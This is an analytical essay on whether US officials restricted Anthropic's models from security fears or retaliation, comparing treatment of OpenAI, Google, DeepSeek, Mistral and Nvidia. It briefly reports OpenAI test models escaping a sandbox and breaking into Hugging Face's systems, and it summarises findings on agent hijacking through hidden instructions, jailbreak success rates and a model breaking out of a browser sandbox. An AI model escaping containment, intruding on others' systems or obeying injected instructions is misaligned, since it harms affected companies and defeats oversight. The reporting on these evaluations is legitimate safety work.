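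That uncertainty matters less for the wider retaliation explanation. Officials could have used ordinary procurement to stop buying Claude, and Amodei had offered to help them do so. Government lawyers replied that this would not deal with Anthropic's role as a subcontractor, but Michael had not mentioned that problem in his memo. In any case, the contractor boycott and the government-wide ban went well beyond what was needed to solve it. They look like punishment for defiance even if speech made no difference. The narrower exclusion is harder to classify, because keeping Claude out of military systems would serve a real need for reliability and also hurt Anthropic.

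### The appeals

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In mid-November, Clearinghouse listed the case as ongoing. Anthropic could also go to the Supreme Court.

In the California case, the government had appealed an earlier order in April that temporarily blocked the designation and the two directives. Both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Bot Mutiny cites a Wired report that both rulings could face years of appeals.

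For now, the section 4713 exclusion stands but the section 3252 designation does not. The exclusion lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work on them. Lin also ruled against the boycott and the government-wide ban, but left the Pentagon and other agencies free to end their contracts with Anthropic lawfully.

### Whether the dispute explains the June export order

Neither court reviewed the June order, which concerned a different danger. In March, officials claimed that the military might not be able to rely on Anthropic. In June, they said they feared that outsiders would use its models for attacks. Lin's finding that nobody seriously expected Anthropic to commit sabotage is therefore weak evidence about whether officials sincerely feared such attacks.

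Her ruling does affect how plausible retaliation should seem at the outset. Someone who accepts it knows that the president and a cabinet secretary punished Anthropic in the name of national security less than four months before the export order. Someone who prefers the D.C. Circuit's ruling has less initial reason to suspect retaliation, but both have to consider the same evidence about June.

Some of that evidence connects the two episodes. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who received Amazon's warning in June, had reposted Trump's order on March 2 and announced that the Treasury was dropping Anthropic. Offices at Commerce, which issued the export order, also removed the company's products in March. So the officials involved in June knew about the dispute. But their departments were following a presidential order that applied to every agency, so their compliance doesn't show that the officials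 held a grudge against Anthropic.

The dispute was also still active when Commerce restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Hegseth had refused to reconsider the designation only nine days earlier, on June 3. But the release of the new models three days before the restriction and Amazon's call one day before it explain the date much better.

In between, relations with parts of the government had improved. In an undisputed account, Anthropic called Amodei's April 17 talks at the White House "productive and constructive", and agencies were arranging to use Mythos. Officials determined to keep punishing Anthropic would have had little reason to cooperate. But they may have needed the model too much to refuse it, so the cooperation is only moderate evidence against a lasting grudge.

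Another difference is that Commerce lifted the June order after 18 days, while the Pentagon has kept fighting for its exclusion in court. If both measures came from one campaign of retaliation, it would be odd for officials to drop the more damaging one so quickly, unless they saw Anthropic's promises to Commerce as enough of a concession.

With both measures, officials acted fast, gave little evidence and chose something broader than the danger seemed to require. These similarities might equally reflect a habit of treating Anthropic harshly or an administration that often works this way, whoever the target is.

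Distrust is the most plausible connection between the Pentagon dispute and the export order. Swingle told the D.C. Circuit in May that trust was the main issue. In June, a senior official said that Anthropic's handling of the vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust. When Amodei told officials on June 12 that Amazon's bypass was narrow, those who had spent months hearing that his company was hostile may have been less willing to believe him. If so, the dispute contributed to the order even if nobody intended the order as revenge.

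David Sacks denies any link between the two. His denial is weak evidence, but nobody has produced a document or a named witness to contradict him. Nothing in the public record on June is comparable to Michael's memo, in which the official making the security case complained about Anthropic's behaviour in the press.

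## Comparing the treatment of OpenAI and other US developers

If officials distrusted Anthropic after the Pentagon dispute, they may have treated it more harshly than they would have treated another company with the same model. Outsiders can't observe what officials were thinking, so the strongest public test of motive is how officials acted when a competitor built something similar. Officials who fear a dangerous ability should restrict it in any company's model, while officials who want to hurt one firm have little reason to restrict its competitors.

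### The request to limit GPT-5.6

On June 24, 12 days after the export order, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government wanted GPT-5.6 to go first to a short list of trusted partners. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period". The request came out of talks with two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy.

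OpenAI's public statement two days later, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), was milder, saying only that the company had told the government which partners were taking part. The two versions are compatible if OpenAI drew up the list and officials could remove names. Altman's version is more informative because he was telling employees how the process would work, though he also had a reason to tell them the delay wasn't his idea.

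In the same statement, OpenAI objected that this kind of process keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including cyber defenders and partners abroad. It complied because it thought this was the best route to a broad release within weeks.

The limit lasted 13 days. During that time CAISI evaluated the model and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions, according to Quartz (2026). Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" in which officials raised concerns and OpenAI resolved them. OpenAI began releasing GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*, calls it the first American frontier model that the government cleared through such a process.

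### How fair the comparison is

GPT-5.6 was comparable to Anthropic's models in the ability officials said they feared. OpenAI reported that Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, was competitive with Mythos Preview on the browser-exploit test ExploitBench. Mythos 5 had done somewhat better on that test, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 only about half as well. Sol was therefore probably a little weaker than the models Commerce restricted, but far closer to them than anything OpenAI had sold before.

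The matching treatment is better evidence because officials had said beforehand that they would vet any model at the level of Mythos. They could easily have said that as an excuse and then left OpenAI alone.

Altman said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross took part in the approval of GPT-5.6. All three had also dealt with Fable in June, so it is hard to attribute any difference in treatment to different offices with different habits.

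OpenAI was on better terms with the administration too, and its president, Greg Brockman, was a major Trump donor. If officials restricted only companies they disliked, OpenAI should have escaped restriction.

The details of the OpenAI limit also weaken one argument that the June order was retaliation, which is that it covered more than the danger required. OpenAI's preview covered all three GPT-5.6 models, although OpenAI said the middle one, Terra, performed about as well as GPT-5.5, which was already on sale. It isn't clear whether officials or OpenAI decided to limit all three models. If officials did, they imposed a broad restriction on a friendly company too.

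On June 26, OpenAI had only about 20 approved customers. That same day, Lutnick let more than 100 American organisations back onto Mythos 5. But Fable, Anthropic's product for the general public, was still unavailable to everyone, so the comparison favours Anthropic less than it seems to.

Quartz reports that Altman confirmed continuing talks about the government taking an equity stake in OpenAI. A stake would give the government a financial reason to treat OpenAI leniently, whatever it thought of Anthropic, which could make OpenAI a worse comparator in future.

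### Who chose the customers

In July, CNBC reported that the administration was extending this control to both companies, in a story reproduced in ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Until then, Anthropic and OpenAI had picked the early users of their best hacking models themselves, through Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's similar Daybreak programme. Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the White House was now dictating who got access. One person said that future releases to partners would need explicit government approval.

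That week the administration had launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse through which government and companies would find and fix software flaws. An unnamed source said it would also put the White House in charge of which companies could use new models. That would go well beyond the June 2 executive order, which lets developers choose whether to involve the government in selecting partners.

A White House official denied that the government approves releases. The official told CNBC that companies took part in any testing or meetings by choice, and that they alone decided when and how widely to release a model.

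The denial accurately describes the executive order but not the previous five weeks, when Commerce imposed a legal licence requirement on Anthropic and Altman told his staff that officials were approving OpenAI's customers one by one. The official may have meant that no law required OpenAI to wait, which is true but leaves out why a company might feel it had to.

The claim about future releases is less certain. Constantin repeated it the next day but relied on CNBC's sources, so the second story doesn't independently confirm it. When OpenAI described its plans for a stronger model in September, it presented the choice of early testers as its own and did not mention government approval. Officials may never have fully carried out the plan, or approval may have become so routine that OpenAI saw no need to mention it.

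If CNBC's sources were right, the policy now applied to both Anthropic and OpenAI. Officials worried about security would be expected to include both companies, but so would officials who simply wanted control over an important industry. Including both is therefore stronger evidence against a vendetta than for a sincere fear of attacks.

### Releases from August to December

OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, was much better at hacking than anything officials had restricted in June. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI reported a score of 100% on ExploitBench. Because the model might have seen the software flaws it covers in training, the company also tested it on 20 newer ones, and during that test the model found and used two previously unknown flaws. In a separate test, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the underlying computer.

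OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first time it had given a model that rating under its safety policy. GPT-5.6 had not reached it.

This time OpenAI slowed the release itself. A White House official said the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration of the delay (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). The government then reviewed Astra under its new framework. Altman stressed that the review was voluntary, adding "But we of course did it" (Axios, *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026). Brockman said officials had asked for no changes (Constantin, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, 2026).

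On September 3, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations in the Daybreak programme. Paying customers and developers would get it "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI kept the most advanced hacking abilities out of both versions.

Google was more cautious with Gemini 4 Argon, which it unveiled on September 30. It released the model only to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts and voluntarily gave the government early access, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the intended successor to Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

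By November, OpenAI was releasing models of this class with much less formality. It gave both GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol a Critical rating for cybersecurity, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Yet it released them to paying users and outside developers on the same day, as Rojas (2026) described in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*. Officials may still have reviewed them beforehand.

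| Model | Hacking ability | Measure | Binding? | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | Same underlying model as Mythos 5, with more safeguards | Export licence for foreign access; Anthropic withdrew it for everyone | Yes | 18 days |
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 78% on ExploitBench | Export licence, eased after 14 days for listed organisations | Yes | 18 days, then still limited to selected US organisations |
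| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | Sol competitive with Mythos Preview, which scored 69% | Preview for roughly 20 partners at the government's request | No | 13 days |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 100% on ExploitBench; rated Critical | Government review; OpenAI's own delay and staged release | No | About four weeks from the announced delay to first release |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | Google's most powerful model | Google's own limit to vetted experts; early government access | No | From September 30 |
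| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (OpenAI) | Both rated Critical | Same-day release to paying users and developers | No known order | No staged release |

The later rows seem to weaken the security explanation, because the government ordered a licence for a model that scored 78% and then suggested no changes to one that scored 100%. But it was also stricter with GPT-5.6 than with Astra, both OpenAI models, so dislike of Anthropic can't fully explain the difference. Something changed between June and September that affected OpenAI as well.

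Several explanations are plausible. By September the administration had a review process, which it had lacked in June. The companies had begun to hold back their own models, so officials had less to ask for. OpenAI had also improved its safeguards. On OpenAI's own set of attempted bypasses, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Chinese competition had also increased. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, the president's adviser David Sacks warned, "This is how you lose the AI race."

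Astra is a poor comparison for Fable because officials judged the two under different conditions. GPT-5.6 is a better one because officials decided on it and Fable close together in time.

In June, officials reportedly demanded that Anthropic make its guardrails impossible to bypass. They then cleared GPT-5.6, even though the model by itself failed to refuse about two-fifths of the requests in OpenAI's test. OpenAI had other safeguards behind the model's refusals, so far fewer attempts may have succeeded in practice. Officials had also dropped the demand on Anthropic by June 30, nine days before GPT-5.6 became public. They seem to have applied an impossible standard to Anthropic for a couple of weeks and then stopped applying it to anyone.

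A more troubling comparison comes from July, when OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a sandbox (a sealed-off testing environment) and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amazon had shown only that Fable might help with an intrusion, whereas this one actually happened. In its account of the aftermath, OpenAI says it paused some training for two weeks but mentions no government order. Someone who suspects favouritism can fairly point to that. However, the intrusion happened during internal testing, so a licence for foreign customers would not have prevented it.

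The treatment of other companies could strengthen or weaken all this. xAI released Grok 5 in April, according to TensorFeed, a site that covers AI, but that was before the June order, so it is weak evidence about equal treatment. Officials' handling of later models from xAI and Meta would be more useful, as would their handling of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2, because a lasting grudge against Anthropic should have caused it more trouble. A lack of news about a release would not settle the matter, since officials may have made a private request that nobody disclosed.

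The government's secrecy makes it harder to compare how it treats different developers. According to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, the large developers have read the review framework, but open-source developers were largely left out. Anthropic was among the companies that commented on a draft, so officials had not shut it out. But without the text, outsiders can't check whether officials apply the same terms to each company.

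### Why Anthropic got an order and OpenAI a request

The clearest difference in treatment is that officials used the law against Anthropic and only asked OpenAI to accept a limit. This difference has a good innocent explanation. Fable was already on sale when officials became alarmed, and by their account Anthropic declined to withdraw it. OpenAI showed the government its plans before launch and agreed to the limit, so officials had no need to issue an order.

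Officials also had a specific complaint about Fable, the bypass Amazon had reported. No public account describes a similar warning about GPT-5.6 before the request. After the episode with the South Korean telecommunications company, officials had also worried about who was using Mythos abroad.

This explanation is persuasive but incomplete. Anthropic says it also worked with the government before launch, and a source close to the company said officials raised no objection. If so, Anthropic never had OpenAI's option of accepting a limited preview before any customer had the product. Withdrawing a model that people already use is more costly and embarrassing than launching one slowly.

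OpenAI also had the advantage of going second. It had just watched Commerce force a competitor's best models off the market, so it knew what might happen if it refused. Its cooperation may reflect that example as much as any greater willingness to help. Officials had also learned that it is easier to stop a model before its release than afterwards.

Some of the difference may result from the lack of a set procedure. Lawmakers criticised the administration's "ad-hoc" approach to AI (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*). Officials who decide case by case will treat similar companies differently even if they have no favourites.

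None of this explains how officials carried out the June order. According to a source at Anthropic, they gave the company 90 minutes to take down its models, and they published no evaluation. OpenAI got two weeks of technical discussion while its partners used the model. Anthropic's case was more urgent because the public could already use Fable, which explains part of the difference. Distrust left over from the Pentagon dispute could explain some of the rest.

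### A worked example

Bayes' rule can show how much these similarities and differences should move someone undecided between security and retaliation as explanations. The numbers here are illustrative guesses about how officials would behave, and another person could reasonably choose different ones.

Suppose we start at even odds between two explanations, that officials acted out of security fears or that they only wanted to punish Anthropic. The first piece of evidence is that they also limited a similar model from OpenAI. Officials with security fears would probably do that, so we give it a probability of 0.7. Officials who only wanted to punish Anthropic would have much less reason to, so we give it 0.2. The likelihood ratio is 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5 in favour of security.

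The second piece of evidence is that officials bound Anthropic by law but only made a request to OpenAI. To avoid counting some of the same information twice, we need the probability of this difference *given* that officials limited both companies. If that probability is 0.3 under the security explanation and 0.6 under the retaliation explanation, the ratio is 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5, which favours retaliation.

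Multiplying the starting odds by both ratios gives:

1 × 3.5 × 0.5 = 1.75

Odds of 1.75 to 1 are the same as a probability of 1.75 / 2.75, or about 64%, for security. That is a modest shift from 50%, and it depends heavily on the guesses:

| What we change | Final odds | Probability of security |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.75 | 64% |
| Vengeful officials are more likely to limit OpenAI too (0.5 instead of 0.2) | 0.70 | 41% |
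| Frightened officials are more likely to order one company and ask the other (0.5 instead of 0.3) | 2.92 | 74% |
| Frightened officials are very unlikely to do so (0.1 instead of 0.3) | 0.58 | 37% |
| We start at 3 to 1 against security | 0.58 | 37% |
| We start at 3 to 1 for security | 5.25 | 84% |

The 0.2 figure deserves the most scrutiny. By the time of the request, security experts and members of both parties had challenged the order against Anthropic, so officials with a grudge might have limited OpenAI to make themselves look fair. But that would have meant delaying a friendly company's main product, and they could more easily have said that GPT-5.6 was less dangerous than Mythos. So 0.2 may be somewhat low, but 0.5 seems too high.

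The figure of 0.3 is probably too low. Fable was already public and GPT-5.6 was not, so even officials who favored neither company might well have issued an order about Fable and only a request about GPT-5.6. Raising the figure strengthens the case that the government acted for security reasons.

The starting odds matter as much as either of these guesses. With the original likelihood ratios, anyone who starts by giving security less than about a 36% chance will still end up thinking retaliation more likely. Someone convinced by Judge Lin's ruling on the Pentagon dispute might easily start below that.

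The calculation also assumes that officials had only one motive. Suppose instead they feared both companies' models but gave Anthropic less benefit of the doubt. They would be as likely to limit OpenAI as officials who cared only about security (0.7), and as likely to treat Anthropic more harshly as officials who wanted revenge (0.6). Multiplying the two probabilities for each explanation gives 0.42 for mixed motives, 0.21 for security alone and 0.12 for retaliation alone. If all three explanations start out equally likely, their probabilities become 56%, 28% and 16%.

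The mixture of fear and dislike does well because it gets the higher number at each step. If we accept the innocent reasons and raise the 0.3 to 0.5, the figures become 47%, 39% and 13%. Retaliation alone still comes last, but the gap between fear and the mixture becomes small. Evidence of what officials planned to do if OpenAI refused would help distinguish those two explanations. For example, a draft export letter addressed to OpenAI would suggest that they were ready to treat it the same way they had treated Anthropic.

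## The same tests applied to DeepSeek, Mistral and Nvidia

The evidence so far comes from one administration and mostly concerns one company. The four explanations should also apply to other governments and to decisions that helped a company, which three cases can test. Several governments banned the Chinese developer DeepSeek from their computers, France tried to spare its own developer Mistral from binding European rules, and the United States let the chipmaker Nvidia sell chips to China after earlier blocking their sale.

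### The DeepSeek bans

On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a free model that came close to the best American models at reasoning. Within about a month, Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea had restricted DeepSeek's products, for different reasons.

Italy's data protection authority acted on privacy grounds. It asked DeepSeek what personal data the company collected and where it stored it. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On January 30, the authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. The order protected ordinary users, and DeepSeek could in principle end it by obeying the law.

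Taiwan and Australia acted on security grounds. Taiwan's digital ministry told public agencies and operators of critical infrastructure not to use DeepSeek because information could leak to China. On February 4, Australia ordered federal agencies to remove it from their devices. Neither government stopped private citizens from using it. Officials with this concern fear that the Chinese state can demand data from any company in China, so a better privacy policy would not satisfy them.

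South Korea acted on both grounds. Its foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked DeepSeek on government computers, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). The country's privacy regulator got DeepSeek to suspend new downloads of its app and found that the company had sent users' data abroad without their consent. Downloads resumed in April 2025 after DeepSeek changed its practices. A regulator whose real aim was to keep out a Chinese competitor would have had little reason to accept those changes.

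The Italian authority had also blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023, so it was hardly protecting OpenAI. Australia had already barred TikTok from government devices, and later in February 2025 it barred the Russian company Kaspersky's security software. This consistency supports the security explanation, but American authorities can also compel American companies to hand over data, and Australia did not ban ChatGPT. Officials who treat China and the United States differently are judging each country's intentions, which is a normal part of security policy, but nobody can check those judgements by testing software.

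The broadest American measure came on July 24, 2026, when Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove them from their systems, along with third-party products built on its models. His department did not publish the order until October. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) gives the fullest account of the text. Agencies can ask for exceptions. Woollacott's *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (2026) reports that the order also covers the agencies' contractors. Private businesses and individuals can still use DeepSeek.

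Homeland Security's main reason was that DeepSeek's servers are in China, so an official who types a sensitive question into its app may be sending it to the Chinese state. But DeepSeek publishes its models, and an American company can run them on its own computers without sending anything to China. The order ties the collection of personal data to "DeepSeek-hosted instances", so the department needed another reason to cover third-party products. It wrote that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", but the research it cited had found vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app, not in the models.

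The government had better evidence than that. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, released on September 30, 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Some tests covered agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for a user. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents based on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. This danger exists wherever the model runs, so the finding supports the ban on third-party products.

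CAISI also found that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. The risk is mostly that criminals could misuse DeepSeek, and removing it from the Treasury's computers does not stop them. Officials reportedly demanded that Anthropic make Fable's safeguards impossible to bypass, yet they left a model with far weaker safeguards available to the public. The best defence of this difference in treatment is that DeepSeek was much less capable. In a later CAISI test, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 32% of a set of hacking puzzles and GPT-5.5 solved 71%, according to NIST.

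Other parts of the 2025 evaluation are about competition. CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models performed worse than American ones, and that one American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates". CAISI tested no models from third countries, so its results cannot show how much of the weakness is specific to Chinese models. This doesn't make the hijacking figures wrong, but CAISI answered to Lutnick, who wanted American companies to win.

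The security case is weakest on how officials treated other Chinese companies. In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of copying American models, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). Chinese law gives the authorities the same powers over all six, but Mullin's order named only DeepSeek and its affiliates. Officials may simply have started with DeepSeek, since it is the best known of the six and the order's number, 2026-01, leaves room for more orders.

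The DeepSeek order followed a better procedure than the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, though both rest on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which also created section 4713. With DeepSeek, an interagency council made a recommendation, Homeland Security reviewed the evidence, and the published order had footnotes and a process for exceptions. With Anthropic, the Pentagon wrote its justification only after Hegseth had announced the result. The DeepSeek order also covers only government systems, unlike the boycott that Hegseth tried to impose on Anthropic. The rougher treatment of an American company with a security clearance than of a Chinese one whose servers are in China is hard to explain by security alone.

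### OpenAI's case against its rival

On March 13, 2025, OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for the administration's AI Action Plan. OpenAI (2025) called DeepSeek "state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available" and compared the risk of building on DeepSeek's models to that of using equipment from Huawei, the Chinese technology company. It warned that the Chinese Communist Party could compel DeepSeek to manipulate its models to cause harm.

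The Internet Governance Project (2025), a group of academics who study internet policy, interpreted this as a request to ban a competitor. That fairly describes OpenAI's interest but overstates its request. OpenAI proposed sorting countries into three tiers and said security requirements for data centres in top-tier countries "could include" a ban on Chinese equipment and on Chinese models that violate privacy or create security risks. It did not ask Washington to stop Americans from using DeepSeek.

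OpenAI had access to officials. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called the administration "incredibly accessible", according to FOX Business' *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan*. But OpenAI was one of many contributors to the AI Action Plan, which drew on more than 10,000 public comments, as the House Science Committee (2026) noted. Anthropic disagrees with OpenAI about much else, but it also raised concerns about DeepSeek in its submission, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic raise alarm over China's Deepseek*.

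When a company and the government want the same thing, their agreement is weak evidence of who persuaded whom. Three other kinds of evidence are more useful.

Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea all acted against DeepSeek before OpenAI's submission, and there is no public sign that OpenAI approached any of them. These governments have different laws and commercial interests but reached a similar conclusion within weeks, so lobbying in Washington was probably not necessary for restrictions on official use. American officials could have reached the same conclusion without lobbying.

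Another test is which of OpenAI's requests the government ignored. OpenAI wanted to keep the three-tier structure of the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan for licensing chip exports, with changes. In May 2025, the Commerce Department said it would not enforce the rule. But OpenAI had also asked the government to evaluate foreign models for back doors and malign influence, and the Action Plan of July 2025 told CAISI to do so. A government worried about Chinese AI would hardly have needed OpenAI to suggest testing it, so this request may only have coincided with what officials already wanted.

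The third is the wording of the government's reasons. Mullin's order describes DeepSeek as "privately-owned", which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim that the state controls it. If Homeland Security had taken its case from OpenAI, it would probably have kept that claim, the most damaging one. OpenAI may still have influenced the order indirectly, since the footnotes cite a House select committee report and OpenAI was in contact with the House's select committee on China.

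OpenAI's influence is much clearer in a related dispute about distillation, or training one model on another's answers. OpenAI began warning officials privately about DeepSeek soon after R1 appeared. In February 2026, it told the House committee that DeepSeek was using "new, obfuscated methods" to get around its defences, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). In a memo on April 23, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused China of industrial-scale copying. Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) described the memo as the first major US response to Silicon Valley's complaints.

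The State Department soon told its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments, according to a cable seen by Reuters and described in The Express Tribune's *US flags DeepSeek, Chinese firms over AI theft allegations* (2026). The day before Kratsios's memo, a House committee had advanced a bill to identify and sanction those responsible, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

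The developers making the complaints are also the victims, and they hold most of the evidence because their servers record the suspicious requests. Lobbying in the broad sense is therefore part of the explanation almost by definition. Officials may still have been right to act, since Kratsios's memo refers to the government's own information and the September advisory came from agencies that can collect intelligence in China. But copying harms developers' profits whether or not it harms national security, so one test of the security case is what danger would remain if the Chinese companies had paid for everything they took.

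The administration also held back from harsher measures. It had considered putting Chinese AI developers on the Entity List, which would effectively have cut them off from American technology unless a licence was granted (Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026). In July, Bessent was still only threatening to do it. One expert told the Associated Press that Trump might not want to upset Xi Jinping before a trip to Beijing planned for May (O'Brien, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*). Governments sometimes restrict or spare a company because of what they want from another government, a motive that none of the four explanations covers.

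Security and privacy concerns are enough to explain the bans on official use, and OpenAI seems to have lobbied for something officials would have done anyway. The companies supplied much of the case for the campaign against distillation and probably affected its timing.

### Mistral and the AI Act

Former researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in Paris in the spring of 2023, and it soon became France's best hope of having a frontier developer. The European Union was then negotiating its AI Act, and in June the European Parliament proposed binding duties for companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products run on.

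France led the resistance. In November, opposition from France, Germany and Italy brought the talks close to collapse. The three governments then circulated a paper proposing "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", with no penalties at first. They wanted the law to govern uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and to leave the underlying models largely alone.

Their stated reason was economic. President Emmanuel Macron warned that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer produced or invented. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, likewise argued that the law should regulate applications. The two positions match closely, but governments had worried about Europe's dependence on American technology long before Mistral existed.

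Mistral's contacts with the French government make this case unusual. Cédric O was France's junior minister for digital affairs until May 2022, then became an adviser to Mistral and one of its early shareholders. In June 2023 he helped organise an open letter in which more than 150 European executives attacked the Parliament's draft. That September, the French government put both O and Mensch on its advisory committee on generative AI. French press reports valued O's stake, which had cost him less than €200, at about €23 million by the end of the year. France's ethics authority had placed conditions on his dealings with former colleagues, and O has said he complied with those conditions.

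Mistral had access, a financial motive and a known request, and the French government took up much the same position. This is stronger evidence for the lobbying explanation than anything public about Amazon's call to Bessent, because Amazon is not known to have asked for an export order. But France had backed national technology champions for decades and might have fought for Mistral without any help from O. Germany also had a developer to protect, Aleph Alpha, but Italy had no company of similar prominence and still signed the paper.

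France lost on the main point. Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, and the final law places binding duties on developers of general-purpose models. They must document their models, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a policy for obeying copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models that pose a "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes systemic risk if a model's training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

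Mistral did get two useful concessions. The threshold was well above any model it had released, and developers that publish a model under a free and open licence are exempt from some of the paperwork unless the model poses a systemic risk. Both concessions also have respectable public justifications, since a threshold spares small developers and outsiders can inspect an open model themselves. Meta, a far bigger company, also benefited from the open-model exemption, so the exemption does not look designed to favour one firm.

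The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. A month earlier, Mensch had joined other European executives in asking for a two-year pause that would have covered these duties. The European Commission refused to delay them, and Mistral signed the voluntary code of practice that helps developers show they comply. In August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine developers. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market in August 2025 into compliance.

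The postponements that people often describe as weakening the AI Act mostly concern another part of it. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses, such as AI in hiring or medical devices, and in 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them until December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. Those rules apply to a wide range of European businesses, many of which had asked for more time. Mistral had also asked for this delay, but it was refused a delay to the rules for its own models, which it needed more.

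Lobbying therefore explains France's position in November 2023 better than it explains the law. On Carpenter and Moss's standard, critics can show that Mistral meant to weaken the rules and acted to do so. They have more trouble showing that the company changed the outcome, since 26 other governments and the Parliament had to agree. The case fits an attempt at corrosive capture that mostly failed.

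### Nvidia's licences for China

Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use to train and run frontier models. American export rules had kept its best chips out of China since 2022, so the company designed weaker ones that complied, including the H20.

In April 2025, the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China, citing the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. It did so by direct notice, much as Commerce did with Anthropic 14 months later. In July, it reversed course and promised the licences. In August, Trump announced that Nvidia would pay the government 15% of its revenue from these sales. He had first asked for 20%. In December, he approved sales of the H200, a chip roughly six times as powerful as the H20, in return for 25%.

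These payments are hard to reconcile with the security explanation, because a chip that helps the Chinese military helps just as much after Nvidia has paid the US Treasury. They also raise a legal problem, since the main export control statute forbids charging a fee for a licence application and the Constitution bans taxes on exports. For the H200, the administration instead charged a 25% import tariff when the chips passed through the United States on their way to China. The tariff may solve the legal problem, but it doesn't reduce the security risk.

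Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump a few days before the reversal in July, and Nvidia had given $1 million to the inauguration. But in April, NPR had reported that the White House dropped its plan to restrict the H20 after Huang attended a dinner at Trump's Florida club, where seats cost $1 million. The government still imposed the restriction within days. The July meeting alone therefore doesn't prove that Huang's access caused the reversal.

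Trade talks with China explain the timing at least as well. China had restricted exports of rare earth magnets, which American manufacturers need, and Bessent described the H20 as a bargaining chip in the negotiations. The H200 decision came about six weeks after Trump met Xi in South Korea. Nvidia's competitor AMD got the same 15% terms for its restricted chip, which suggests the policy served more than one company's interests.

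Lutnick and Sacks also defended the sales on strategic grounds, arguing that selling older chips would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and deprive Huawei of customers. Chinese officials gave this argument some support when they discouraged companies from buying the H20, apparently because they feared that dependence. The argument is weaker for the H200, which was only one generation behind Nvidia's best. On the day Trump approved its sale, the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a ring that smuggled H100 and H200 chips to China, and a federal prosecutor described such chips as vital to modern military applications.

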